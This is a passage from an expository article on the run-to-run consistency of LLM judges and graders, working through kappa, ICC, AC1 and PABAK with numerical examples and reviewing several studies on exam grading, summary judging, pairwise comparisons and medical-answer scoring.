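The highest and lowest of the four totals differed by at most 2 points out of 40 for 87.1% of students and by at most 3 points for 93.1%. The other 30 students had totals that varied by more than 3 points.

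### From 28 steady criteria to an unsteady total

Agreement was much higher on single criteria than on totals. All four runs gave the same result for 97.07% of the 12,180 script-criterion pairs, and they split three to one on 2.09% and two to two on 0.84%.

From these shares, the average agreement between two runs is 97.07% + 2.09% / 2 + 0.84% / 3 = 98.4%. Four runs form six pairs. All six pairs agree when the runs are unanimous, three agree in a three-to-one split, and two agree in a two-to-two split.

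Each total depends on 28 of these decisions, so even rare changes in individual decisions can change about a third of the totals between two runs. If each decision independently had a 98.4% chance of matching, two runs would match on all 28 about 63% of the time (0.984 to the power of 28). The observed 67.5% is slightly higher, probably because the unstable decisions are concentrated in certain scripts and because two changes occasionally cancel out. The same calculation for four runs gives 43%, compared with the observed 49.0%.

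The ICC moves in the opposite direction. Students averaged about 15 points out of 40, so if they met about 38% of the criteria, kappa for a single criterion would be about 0.97 with all the criteria pooled. The ICC for the total is higher, at 0.991, because strong students earn points on many criteria. The differences between students therefore add up over the test, while random changes partly cancel. Totals rank students more consistently than single criteria do, even though a total is less likely to repeat exactly.

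Stability varied by criterion. The two least stable criteria had unanimous decisions on 88.3% and 91.5% of the scripts, and both belonged to a proof in which the model had to judge whether the student's written argument was sufficient. Criteria about equations, coordinates or numerical values usually had unanimous decisions on at least 96% of scripts.

With a pass mark of 20, 412 of the 435 students (94.7%) got the same result in all four runs. The other 23 passed in some runs and failed in others. The mean pairwise kappa for passing is between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on how those 23 students' results split across the runs. The researchers note that these students' average score was 19.88 and conclude that only borderline scripts were affected. The average doesn't show that every one of the 23 scripts was borderline, but most must have been, since few totals varied by more than 3 points.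 Having people regrade every script within about 3 points of the pass mark would therefore catch most of the unstable results.

Averaging four grading runs would be less useful for accuracy, because the average correlated with the human graders' totals at 0.967, compared with 0.962 to 0.966 for the separate runs.

### Does splitting a grade into yes-or-no criteria make it repeatable?

The geometry researchers credit their yes-or-no criteria with making the grading highly repeatable. This is plausible because a narrow question leaves less room for judgment than a request for a mark out of 40. But they didn't have the model grade the same scripts with a single overall mark, so their experiment can't show how much the criteria helped.

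Several tests on software tasks also found that AI judges usually repeat their yes-or-no decisions. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers to questions about software projects, five times each. The five runs agreed on all but four of the 510 rubric items (99.2%), and the mean kappa between pairs of runs was 0.983. Three experts had reviewed the criteria beforehand, and the researchers removed any that at least two of them found ambiguous, invalid or too prescriptive.

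In that benchmark, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. The four unstable items could belong to four different answers, so as few as 26 of the 30 answers (87%) might have a stable result. The paper doesn't report the actual share.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this kind of rule can matter. Two judges graded the same 52 research papers, written by AI agents, four times each, using detailed rubrics in which one failed item could make the whole paper fail.

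| All four runs agree on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Items about the research direction | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Items about research integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Whether the paper passes on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| The overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude was steadier than GPT-6 Astra on single items but much less steady on the overall grade. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude's changed decisions more often affected the items that determined whether a paper passed, while GPT-6 Astra's more often affected papers that had already failed on something else. A judge that finds several faults in every paper can therefore give very repeatable verdicts, because a paper still fails if the judge changes its mind about one fault. When points are added up, as in the geometry exam, a changed decision changes the total only by the points for that criterion.

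The wording of the criteria may matter as well. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) had GPT-5 judge yes-or-no items five times each. GPT-5's answers varied between runs on 2 of 100 items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9 of 100 written by a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. With so few items, the difference could be due to chance.

A model that grades consistently with one rubric can still give different scores when the rubric changes. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a model judge 400 code changes five times with fixed rubrics, most of which had about ten criteria. Only 4.8% of the yes-or-no decisions varied, and 275 of the 400 scores were identical every time. The average correlation between runs was 0.985. When another model wrote new rubrics for the same tasks, scores typically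 varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric (a spread of 0.081 compared with 0.020, on a scale from 0 to 1).

They also found that more reasoning made the judge less consistent. At a medium reasoning setting, 6.9% of the decisions varied, and the correlation between runs fell to 0.964. The criteria were the same, so the format doesn't determine consistency by itself. Stadler and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their four models scored the same six narrow criteria with kappas ranging from 0.32 to 1.00.

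GPT-4o-mini's lower ICC of 0.417 came from single overall ratings of research papers. The difference could arise because GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model than Gemini 3.8 Flash, because it saw only the abstracts, or because the quality of a paper is harder to judge than a geometry answer. A fair test would have one model grade the same scripts several times with an overall mark and several times with criteria, then compare the totals and the pass-or-fail results.

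## When nearly every submission gets the same score

Two runs can agree on most submissions and still have a kappa near zero if almost every score is the same. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had both models convert 215 free-text ultrasound reports about growths in or near the ovaries into a standard format. Each model converted each report three times at a temperature of 0.7. Three senior radiologists then rated the results as structured, as partially structured, or as unstructured or wrong. All three versions got the same rating for 81.4% of the reports with DeepSeek-R1 and 84.2% with GPT-4. Yet the quadratically weighted Fleiss' kappa was 0.138 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.005 for GPT-4.

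Here the models wrote the reports and the radiologists, not an LLM, classified them, so a changed rating could come from either. But the coefficient behaves the same way whoever does the scoring, so an LLM grader that gives nearly everyone full marks will have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the skewed ratings, since the radiologists rated the vast majority of versions as structured. They consider the share of unanimous ratings more meaningful. The low kappa also suggests that poor versions were spread across the reports almost at random. After a majority vote over the three versions, only one of GPT-4's 215 reports was rated poor. So most of the 34 reports without a unanimous rating probably had just one poor version, which makes roughly 35 poor versions out of 645, or 5.4%. If these had been spread at random, all three versions of a report would have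 been good about 85% of the time (0.946 cubed), almost exactly the agreement observed.

A kappa near zero therefore means that a report that failed in one run was no more likely than the others to fail in another. A majority vote over three runs removes most of these random failures. DeepSeek-R1's failures recurred slightly more often, and seven of its reports still failed after the vote.

The researchers also report that at least two of the three versions got the same rating for more than 95% of reports. This is a weak test of consistency, because the figure would always be 100% with only two possible ratings, and would be 78% with three possible ratings, each equally likely and chosen at random.

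### The same two slips with less spread

Suppose an LLM grader scores 20 submissions from 0 to 3. In run F, 18 submissions get a 3 and two get a 2. Run G is the same except that one submission moves from 3 to 2 and another from 2 to 3. Exact agreement is 90%, and the runs' scores differ by an average of 0.10 steps per submission.

If the scores were assigned at random in the same proportions, a submission would get a 3 in one run and a 2 in the other 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The chance distance is therefore 0.18 steps, and linear kappa is 1 − 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.444. Two disagreements of the same size gave a kappa of 0.912 when the scores were spread over the whole scale. Changing the weights wouldn't change kappa here, because all three kappas are equal when only two adjacent scores occur.

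The next table keeps the two slips and changes only how many submissions get each score. Exact agreement is 90% in every row.

| Submissions with a 3 and a 2 in each run | Average distance | Chance distance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 16 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 18 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.095 | −0.05 |

In the last row, each run gives a 2 to only one submission, and it is a different submission each time. The grader changed only two scores, by one step each, but it missed its only chance to pick out the same weak submission in both runs.

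For runs F and G, kappa depends on very little data. As long as each run gives exactly two 2s, kappa can take only three values: 1 if both runs give their 2s to the same submissions, 0.444 if they have one in common, and −0.111 if they have none. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.33, compared with about 0.06 for the example with spread-out scores. Reaching a standard error of 0.06 with this skewed distribution would require around 600 submissions.

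Bootstrapping is also a problem, because about 4% of resamples of these 20 submissions would contain only submissions that got a 3 in both runs, and kappa is undefined for those resamples.

### Runs that give everyone the same score

Suppose run H gives all 20 submissions a 3. It differs from run F by one step on two submissions, so the average distance is 0.10. The chance distance is also 0.10, because shuffling identical scores changes nothing. Kappa is therefore 0, as it is whenever one run is constant and the other isn't, no matter how many submissions they differ on.

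If both runs give every submission a 3, the observed and chance distances are both 0, so kappa is 1 − 0/0, which is undefined even though the runs agree perfectly. If one run gives all 3s and the other all 2s, kappa is 0.

*Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management* (2026), a systematic review of research in Nigeria, reports undefined kappas for two pairs of human reviewers who had each excluded every article in their batch. The review rightly describes this as consensus. Software can hide the problem. According to *IRR Krippendorff's Alpha Data Quality Warnings*, a help page for RCampus' rubric-scoring software, alpha is also undefined when all scores are identical, but the system returns a value anyway.

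A researcher who averages kappa over several pairs of runs has to decide how to treat undefined values. If a third run that gives only 3s is added to runs F and H, the three kappas are 0, 0 and undefined, while exact agreement is 90%, 90% and 100%. The mean kappa is 0 if the researcher excludes the undefined pair and 0.33 if they count it as 1.

Counting an undefined kappa as 1 would give a perfect kappa to a program that printed a 3 for every submission without reading it. Counting it as 0 would treat the runs' perfect agreement as chance-level agreement. The safest choice is to average the defined kappas, state how many pairs are missing from the mean, and give exact agreement for all pairs.

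The same applies to a mean across criteria. If four criteria have kappas of 0.80 and the fifth is undefined, the mean is 0.80 if the fifth is left out, 0.84 if it is counted as 1, and 0.64 if it is counted as 0. A reader needs to know that the 0.80 covers four of the five criteria.

Researchers can also weight each kappa by its chance distance (the disagreement expected by chance) when averaging. A pair of runs with an undefined kappa then gets a weight of zero, and a pair whose scores barely vary has little effect on the mean. Researchers who do this should say so, because most papers report a simple mean.

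### A negative ICC from steady scores

The ICC has the same weakness. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots six questions about childhood obesity, three times each. Two physicians scored every answer from 0 to 5, giving one point for each criterion it met, such as accuracy or the absence of stigmatizing language. The single-run ICCs ranged from −0.400 for DeepSeek to 0.429 for Gemini.

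An estimated share of variance can be negative, even though the true share can't, when scores vary more between runs of the same question than between questions. The published averages and pass rates are detailed enough to reconstruct the scores of three of the models.

| Model | ICC | Questions with the same score in all three runs | Exact agreement between two runs | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
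| Gemini | 0.429 | 2 of 6 | 56% | 0.44 |
| ChatGPT | −0.111 | 4 of 6 | 78% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek | −0.400 | 5 of 6 | 83% | 0.33 |

DeepSeek repeated its scores most often but had the lowest ICC, while Gemini repeated them least often and had the highest. Sixteen of DeepSeek's 18 answers got a 2. The other two got a 1 and a 4, both on the question about general obesity risk. A swing that large lowers the ICC sharply, and DeepSeek's scores had almost no differences between questions to offset it. Gemini's averages ranged from 1.00 on physical activity to 2.33 on general risk, so its more frequent changes lowered its ICC less.

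Wang and colleagues acknowledge that near-uniform scores make DeepSeek's ICC unstable, but they still conclude from the seven ICCs that reproducibility was limited overall. The ICCs are weak evidence for that, because there were only six questions and most were answered about equally well. The reconstructed scores are more informative, showing that DeepSeek was consistent on five questions and erratic on one.

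In the same study, the two physicians passed all 126 answers on the criterion about stigmatizing language. The paper lists their kappa as not applicable and gives the observed agreement of 100% beside it. This is a sensible way to report a criterion on which every answer gets the same score.

### Whether kappa is at fault

Statisticians have argued about such results for decades. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, cite Feinstein and Cicchetti among kappa's critics. In their 1990 article, *High agreement but low kappa*, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes, the first of which is the one above, where unbalanced totals lower kappa despite high agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) notes that this paradox affects all kappa-type coefficients.

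The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when the two sets of totals differ. Suppose run J gives a 2 to the same two submissions as run F and to two more. The runs again agree on 18 of 20, but the chance distance is now 0.26 and kappa is 0.615, compared with 0.444 for F and G. A grader that has become stricter therefore looks more consistent than one whose score changes leave the totals the same. Most of the rise comes from the greater spread that the extra 2s add. If both runs gave three 2s and had two of them in common, their totals would match and kappa would still be 0.608.

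One response is to replace kappa with the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). PABAK fixes chance agreement at 50% for two categories, so it equals twice the exact agreement minus 1. It is 0.80 for F and G. Skew doesn't affect PABAK, but it only restates exact agreement on another scale.

Xia, Lai and colleagues (2025) used PABAK in *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models*. Three LLMs judged 30 medical studies twice on eight items, and the researchers reduced the answers to low or high risk of bias. GPT-4o gave the same answer both times in 97.09% of cases on average. Its mean PABAK was 94.17%, which matches the formula apart from rounding. The paper also reports a mean Cohen's kappa of 96.52% for GPT-4o. With two categories and agreement this high, kappa can't be noticeably above PABAK, so either the two figures come from different tables or at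 least one is wrong.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters guess at random on only some cases and are certain about the rest, whereas Cohen treated every score as random. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's own handbook, calls AC1 a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa.

For two categories, Gwet estimates the share of guesses as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one category. With π = 0.9, this is 36%. Random guesses between two categories agree half the time, so chance agreement is half of 36%, or 18%. AC1 for runs F and G is therefore (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

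The table compares the three coefficients when each run gives a 3 to 90% of submissions and a 2 to the rest.

| Overlap between the runs' 2s | Exact agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| What chance would give | 82% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| None | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Vach and Gerke use the example in the last row to argue against AC1. With these totals, 80% is the lowest agreement possible, yet AC1 is 0.76. If a grader assigned its few 2s at random in each run, the expected AC1 would be 0.78. Vach and Gerke also show that, for the same exact agreement, AC1 rises as the scores become more skewed, whereas kappa falls. They think kappa should fall, because high agreement is easier to reach by chance when nearly all the scores are the same.

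AC1's estimate of guessing is also doubtful for grading. If half the students pass because half the work is good, AC1 still estimates the share of guessed grades, 4π(1 − π), as 1, as if the grader had flipped a coin for everyone. Such an assumption is less necessary with an LLM grader, because further runs can show directly which submissions get unstable scores.

On longer scales, AC1 also depends on the number of available scores, including those no submission received. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) gives the general chance term, which sums π(1 − π) over the categories and divides by the number of categories minus one. If we treat runs F and G as using a four-point scale, chance agreement falls from 0.18 to 0.06 and AC1 rises to 0.89, although no submission got a 0 or a 1. AC2, the weighted version for ordinal scales, is 0.96 with linear weights.

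Stadler and colleagues used AC1 and AC2 to compare LLM scores with those of experts. Vach and Gerke point out that such values can't be interpreted on Landis and Koch's scale, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025). Interpreting them this way is a common mistake. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, applied the scale's labels to AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which helped to popularise the statistic.

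Much of the dispute disappears once we separate absolute from relative measures, as de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) do in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*. An absolute measure describes how often or how far two ratings differ. A relative measure, such as kappa, compares those differences with the variation among the people or things rated. Scales that are off by half a kilogram are good enough for weighing adults but not newborn babies, even though the error is the same.

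In their example, two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 pairs of X-rays (82.6%). Kappa is 0.45 if they see joint damage progressing in 80% of the pairs and 0.63 if they see it in about 37%. The authors conclude that clinicians need an absolute measure because they want to know whether a colleague would give the same diagnosis.

The share of scores that changed between runs tells a student how likely a second run would have been to change their grade. Between runs F and G, 10% of scores changed, each by one step. Kappa instead measures whether the grader picks out the same weaker submissions each time. In runs F and G it did so for one of two, which is too little data for any coefficient to give strong evidence either way.

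### What to report beside kappa

The score distribution for each run should come first, because it shows whether the scores varied enough for kappa to be informative. It also shows whether one run was harsher, a difference that may not lower kappa and can even raise it. Exact agreement and the average distance then show how many scores changed and by how much. For F and G, a full report would give 18 scores of 3 and two scores of 2 in each run, exact agreement of 90%, an average distance of 0.10 steps and a linear kappa of 0.44.

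de Vet and colleagues recommend one more figure, the agreement on each score separately. It is twice the number of submissions that got the score in both runs, divided by the number of times the two runs gave it in total. Both F and G gave a 3 to 17 submissions, so agreement on a 3 is 34/36, or 94%. They gave a 2 to only one submission in common, so agreement on a 2 is 2/4, or 50%. A teacher who plans to review every submission below full marks would learn more from that 50% than from the overall 90%, provided that the report also states how few submissions it rests on.

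Scores may be skewed because the submissions are all good, or because the grader is too lenient to use the rest of the scale, as with a criterion on which LLM judges give almost only top marks. Grading some work that is known to be weak would help to tell these apart, and would also show whether the grader recognises such work consistently. However, the kappa from that test would apply only to the set with the weak work added. It would usually be higher than the kappa for an ordinary class, just as the nonsense answers in Hackl and colleagues' study raised GPT-4's ICC.

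## Judges of summaries, chatbot answers and projects that disagree with themselves

Some graders do give different verdicts from run to run, although skewed scores can also make a consistent grader look inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three LLM judges three times each on three kinds of task, with the same prompts and settings, including a temperature of 0.6. The judges were Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), a Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters).

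On SummaC, a collection of about 5,200 news summaries, the judges decided whether each summary was factually consistent with its article. On SummEval, they scored 1,700 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion. On MT-Bench, they read two chatbots' replies to the same user and chose the better chatbot or declared a tie. The researchers used the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that at least two people had also judged.

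They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha because percentage agreement doesn't account for chance. They preferred alpha to the kappas because it handles any number of runs, missing scores and different kinds of scale. With three complete runs, alpha is usually close to a mean pairwise kappa with similar weights.

| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 |
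| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 0.563 |

None of these reaches 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. With two labels, chance disagreement can't exceed 50%, so Llama's 0.326 means that two of its runs disagreed on at most about 34% of the summaries. Two Qwen 3 runs disagreed on at most 11%.

On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of comparisons. On each of the rest, at most one of the three pairs of runs agreed, so the average agreement between two runs was at most about 74% (61.3% plus a third of 38.7%).

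On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were highly consistent on coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent on fluency. Llama did best of the three only on fluency. The prompt defined fluency by grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, so the criterion isn't obviously vague. If most summaries got the same fluency score, alpha could be low even though few scores changed. The paper doesn't report exact agreement for each criterion, which would show whether that happened.

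### More runs don't make a judge more consistent

Haldar and Hockenmaier repeated the SummaC test with up to five runs and found no significant difference in alpha. This is expected, because extra runs make estimates of alpha and mean kappa more precise but don't systematically raise or lower them.

More runs would also have added little precision. If the 5,200 summaries are independent, three runs already give Llama's alpha a standard error of only about 0.01. The result therefore supports using three runs to measure a judge's consistency on a large test set, but it doesn't show that three runs are enough to settle the verdict on any one summary.

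### Majority votes and turning sampling off

For each summary in SummaC, the researchers also compared the majority verdict of the three runs with human labels. They then turned sampling off so that the judge would give the same verdict every time. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on consistent summaries and accuracy on inconsistent ones. The column for independent errors is an estimate that assumes a judge has the same probability p of being right on every summary, so at least two of three runs are right with probability 3p² − 2p³.

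| Judge | One run (average) | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance, but the evidence that it does worse than a single ordinary run is weak. The losses were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, and none is larger than the standard deviation between that judge's ordinary runs (2.06, 0.50 and 0.32). A user who turns sampling off gives up the gain from a majority vote, which was 1.2 to 2.5 points and took three times as many gradings.

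Taking a majority vote helped much less than it would have if the errors had been independent. Llama got about half of the possible gain, DeepSeek-R1 30% and Qwen 3 an eighth. Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge and gained least because it repeated most of its errors.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several votes from the same judge at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how strongly the votes' errors were correlated. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky choices between two answers, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. Predictions of the majority vote's accuracy were typically off by 0.078 when they assumed independent votes, compared with 0.008 when they allowed for the correlation.

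The smallest Qwen3 judge, their most striking example, had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The result is less informative than it looks, because a judge that is right less than half the time shouldn't benefit from voting anyway. Three independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.445.

### How many votes settle a comparison

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, each judging every pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of those trials whose verdict differed from the most common one for that pair.

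The average flip rate was 13.6%, but most of the instability came from a minority of questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict 50 times on each of 11 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the rates would probably be lower if the answers differed more in quality.

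Yagubyan then resampled the trials to find how many votes are needed for the majority to match the verdict of all 50. One vote matched it 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90% and 11 votes 95%. On the most variable questions, 15 votes reached only 90% and reaching 95% took more than 50, although the abstract gives 15 as the number needed for those questions.

An average of 11 doesn't describe a typical question. The next table shows how many votes are needed for a 95% chance that the majority matches the judge's more common verdict, assuming votes are independent and only two verdicts are possible.

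| Flip rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 30% | about 15 |
| 40% | about 65 |
| 46% | about 420 |

GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% on two questions. On such a question, a majority vote over 11 trials would match the more common verdict only about 61% of the time, and even the 50-trial verdict used as the reference could easily have been the opposite. Reporting a near-tie makes more sense than running more trials. Yagubyan suggests running 5 to 10 trials on every comparison, then 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones.

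The number of runs needed depends on their purpose. A few runs over many submissions can measure a judge's consistency, but a stable verdict may take one run for an easy submission and hundreds for a borderline one.

Consistency also depends on what the grade should be stable against. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a simulated example in which three models score 120 responses with four versions of a prompt, five times each. Alpha between runs of the same model and prompt is 0.91 to 0.94. But if the score should also hold for other suitable models and prompts, only 74% of the variance in a single score comes from differences between responses (leaving aside how strict each model or prompt is overall). Averaging five runs raises this to 78%, and by the same formula unlimited runs would raise it only to 80%. Four gradings split across two models and two prompts reach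 88%. The variances are invented, so the percentages don't describe real judges, but in general, repeating runs can't average out disagreements between models or prompts.

Yagubyan found some evidence that prompt wording affects verdicts. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, with 20 trials per prompt, though some of the changes on close questions could be due to chance.

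### Scores for data-science projects

When a grader gives a number instead of a verdict, you can average its scores across runs. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, seven models wrote projects and graded them with a 26-item, 108-point rubric, and the researcher converted the scores to percentages. Each model graded about 21 final projects three times, with the same files and the same record of whether the code ran. Only 12% of projects got three identical scores, and the average difference was almost 4 percentage points.

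For any three numbers, the gap between the highest and lowest is 1.5 times the average difference between pairs, so a typical project's highest and lowest scores were about 6 points apart. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Averaging three gradings reduces this to 2 points, and reducing it to 1 point would require averaging about 12.

The average difference between runs was about 2 points for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Gemini still gave 33% of its projects the same score on each run, more than any other grader, because many of its scores were at the maximum. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave many perfect scores, and the two graders account for about 12 of the 17 or 18 projects with identical scores.

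This noise makes it hard to tell whether a revised project is better. Each writer revised its project twice, and 51% of the score changes after the second revision were smaller than the grader's run-to-run difference. But the average score rose by 5 points in that round, and grading noise alone would move the average of 147 projects by only about 0.4 points. The scores can therefore show that revision helped overall, but not which projects improved.

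In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini judged 200 answers per task ten times. The average scores were stable enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the confidence intervals were about as wide as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking.

Picking the best of several versions is even more sensitive to noise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight successive attempts at converting each of 39 tables, and scored every attempt three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the attempts, but the same attempt or attempts came top every time for only 16 tables.

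### What goes with low consistency

Borderline cases are the best-supported explanation for verdicts that change between runs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Jev made five passes over the same material, each time estimating the probability that an answer met a criterion. On one set of answers, about 3% of its yes-or-no verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

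All three judges in *Rating Roulette* had a lower alpha on MT-Bench, where they chose between two answers, than on SummaC, where they labelled a single summary. The format may not explain the gap, because the two tests also differ in their material, number of labels and version of alpha. The Qwen3 judges on LLMBar also chose between two answers, and their votes were almost perfectly consistent.

Yagubyan's judges compared the answers directly and also scored each one separately from 1 to 10, so the two formats can be roughly compared. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the noise follows a bell curve, picking the winner by scoring each answer once would give the less common result at least a third of the time. Direct comparison did so only 13.6%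 of the time, so the closeness of the answers probably mattered more than the format.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the flip rates include any effect of order as well as sampling noise. At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini split evenly on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching. If those trials were shuffled too, a judge that always chose the first answer would also produce an even split. Keeping the order fixed in half of the trials would separate the two explanations.

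Evidence is mixed on whether vague criteria make judges inconsistent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that detailed instructions substantially reduced the variation in judges' scores. In *Rating Roulette*, however, adding ten worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning changed alpha on SummaC by less than 0.02.

LLM judges can also give very consistent verdicts on subjective criteria. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had LLM judges answer yes-or-no questions about AI-written workplace documents. Some questions were objective, such as whether a text stayed within a word limit, and others were subjective, such as whether its tone was constructive. Agreement between runs was above 99% for both kinds, but the judges' stated reasons varied much more. On questions that required counting, as few as 19% of the runs gave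 matching reasons. The verdicts may have been so consistent partly because the answers were clear-cut.

Fine scales reduce exact agreement, but it is harder to establish whether they make a judge less consistent in any other sense. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Scores from different scales agreed less on open-ended tasks than on more objective ones. But the models ran at a temperature of 1, so part of that disagreement may be run-to-run noise. Testing the effect of scale on consistency requires repeated runs on each scale. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, varying the scale and the detail of the criteria separately, and found that strong proprietary models are not necessarily consistent.

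Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that newer and larger models are more consistent. Their results don't support the claim about size, because Llama 3.1, the least consistent judge, has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen 3. Llama 3.1 is also the oldest of the three models and the only one not trained to reason at length before answering, so the results can't separate the effect of age from that of reasoning training.

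The data-science study allows a cleaner comparison because it includes a stronger and a weaker model from each of two companies. The average difference between scores was about 2 points for the stronger models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and about 4 for the weaker ones, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. The graders scored different projects, but by the same seven writers, so the stronger models probably were more consistent on this task. Newer models aren't always more consistent, though. GPT-4.1-mini's scores were more consistent than GPT-4o-mini's (single-run ICCs of 0.77 and 0.58), but its choices between answers were not (flip rates of 13.9% and 13.3%).

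## Graders that agree with themselves but not with people

An LLM judge can repeat its scores reliably and still disagree with the people it is meant to replace. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams and colleagues tested LLM judges on medical advice. Five AI models and a group of local clinicians had answered questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five LLM judges and six other clinicians then scored about 3,000 of the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, clarity and understanding of the local context. Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than one point apart.

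The mean quadratic kappa between repeated runs of the same judge was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.04. It was 0.53 between different judges, 0.32 between clinicians and 0.22 between judges and clinicians.

The paper doesn't make clear which judges the 0.90 describes, or whether the 0.04 includes differences between models. The results section describes three runs of every model, but the methods section describes repeats only for the best-performing one. If the researchers repeated only that model, both figures may come from three run pairs, and the consistency of the other four judges is unknown.

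The clinicians' kappa of 0.32 is surprisingly low for people who had already discussed their larger disagreements. They probably used little of the scale. If a third of their scores differed by one point, for example, that kappa would imply a standard deviation of only about half a point. Krippendorff's alpha was slightly higher for the clinicians (0.55) than for the judges (0.50), so the paper's claim that LLM judges agree with one another more than clinicians do depends on which coefficient is used.

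Williams and colleagues also compared average scores, counting a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the eleven criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. Even Claude's four results are limited evidence of agreement, because a judge can match the clinicians' average while giving high scores to different answers than they did.

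No judge matched the clinicians on whether an answer avoided demographic bias. The judges gave almost every answer full marks, while the clinicians saw bias in some. Kappa is a poor measure of consistency when nearly all the scores are the same, but exact agreement between runs on this criterion must have been close to 100%, so more runs would have produced the same full marks.

### The same consistency with better agreement

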